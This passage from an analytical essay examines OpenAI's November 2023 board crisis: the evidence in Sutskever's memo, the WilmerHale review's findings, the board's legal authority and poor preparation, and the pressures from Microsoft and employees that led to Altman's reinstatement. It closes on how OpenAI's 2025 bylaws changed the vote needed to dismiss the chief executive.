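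Much of the evidence came from Murati. Sutskever got most or all of the screenshots from her and repeated what she had told him about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, without checking with the executive she named as her source. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed review by the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through that review, and he had not spoken to the company lawyer involved. The memo named several people the directors might want to interview. Sutskever did not recall any discussion of interviewing them, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

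WilmerHale's findings are consistent with much of this testimony. The new board hired the firm on 8 December 2023, and it conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found a "breakdown in trust" and concluded that the public statement of 17 November had accurately given the previous board's reasons for dismissing Altman. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company.

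The firm concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. That fits Toner's explanation that it was about supervision. Safety was still relevant, because a board that cannot trust its chief executive's reports also cannot rely on his assurances about safety reviews.

The review warrants some caution because OpenAI published only its own summary, and the directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the agreement that reinstated Altman. Still, the summary is not wholly favorable to him. Its finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" leaves open whether that conduct could justify removal. Taylor also told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to O'Brien and Hadero.

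### Did the structure work in law and fail in practice?

Guest and Meaker quote the philosopher Toby Ord's reply to Altman's June 2023 remark: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." During the crisis, Fortune argued that the directors would prove that Altman's structure had failed if they rehired him and resigned. On this view, the board had the legal right to dismiss him and used it for a proper reason, but people with money at stake forced it to back down, and OpenAI's rules could not prevent this.

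The legal part of this argument is strong. Four directors dismissed the chief executive without asking any investor, no court overturned the decision, and only the directors could reverse it. Doubts remain about the unpublished bylaws and the notice to Brockman.

The directors' reason for dismissing Altman also has good support, though there is less agreement about their judgment. Aprill and colleagues argue that directors who believed Altman was obstructing their oversight were doing their duty by acting on that belief. Such directors could still have been wrong about the facts, or about whether dismissal was the best response. They could instead have demanded regular reports, appointed their own staff or given Altman a warning.

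Money only partly explains the reversal. Microsoft's offer and the risk to the share sale made it harder for the board to hold out, and both would have mattered less if OpenAI had not depended on one investor and paid its staff in equity. But Shear had no known stake in OpenAI, and he too was ready to leave unless the directors produced evidence, so money does not explain his threat. It probably does not fully explain Sutskever's change of mind either.

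The 2019 rules did nothing about this pressure, which came mostly from people who were not directors, and it is not obvious what rule could have prevented it. California law generally voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a promise by Microsoft not to hire OpenAI's employees could have raised antitrust problems. A second supplier of computing power and a plan for running the company without Altman would have helped more than another rule about voting.

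The rival explanation is that the directors prepared and explained the removal badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way", but nearly all of them threatened to quit. Two months after the firing, Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) still described the reasons for the clash as "speculative and vague".

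The directors had some reasons for secrecy. They feared Altman would stop them if he found out, and a detailed public explanation could have exposed Murati and others as sources or invited lawsuits. The directors were aware of the legal risk during the crisis. Toner said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she considered an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Investors were also considering legal action, and the 2016 bylaws allowed the nonprofit to pay directors' legal costs but did not generally require it to.

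The directors could have prepared better before the vote while still keeping it secret. They could have questioned Murati themselves, checked her claims against documents, and made sure she would support the decision in public. They could also have written a fuller statement for employees and found a successor willing to stay. Instead, within five days they lost the backing of their main witness, the author of their memo, and the chief executive they had chosen to replace Murati.

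Poor preparation therefore better explains how quickly the board lost support, while OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft and its own staff explains why the directors could not wait for tempers to cool. A better-prepared board would have had a real chance of keeping Altman out, but OpenAI's employees would still have had a job offer from Microsoft and a share sale they did not want to lose.

David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, found that bylaws OpenAI adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of the corporation's nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board had previously been enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) presents this as making Altman harder to fire. The effect depends on the size of the board and how many employees sit on it. On a board of ten where only the chief executive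 is an employee, two-thirds of the other nine is six votes, the same as a majority of all ten. Under the new rule, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could not have voted in November 2023, and any two of the three outside directors could have dismissed Altman.
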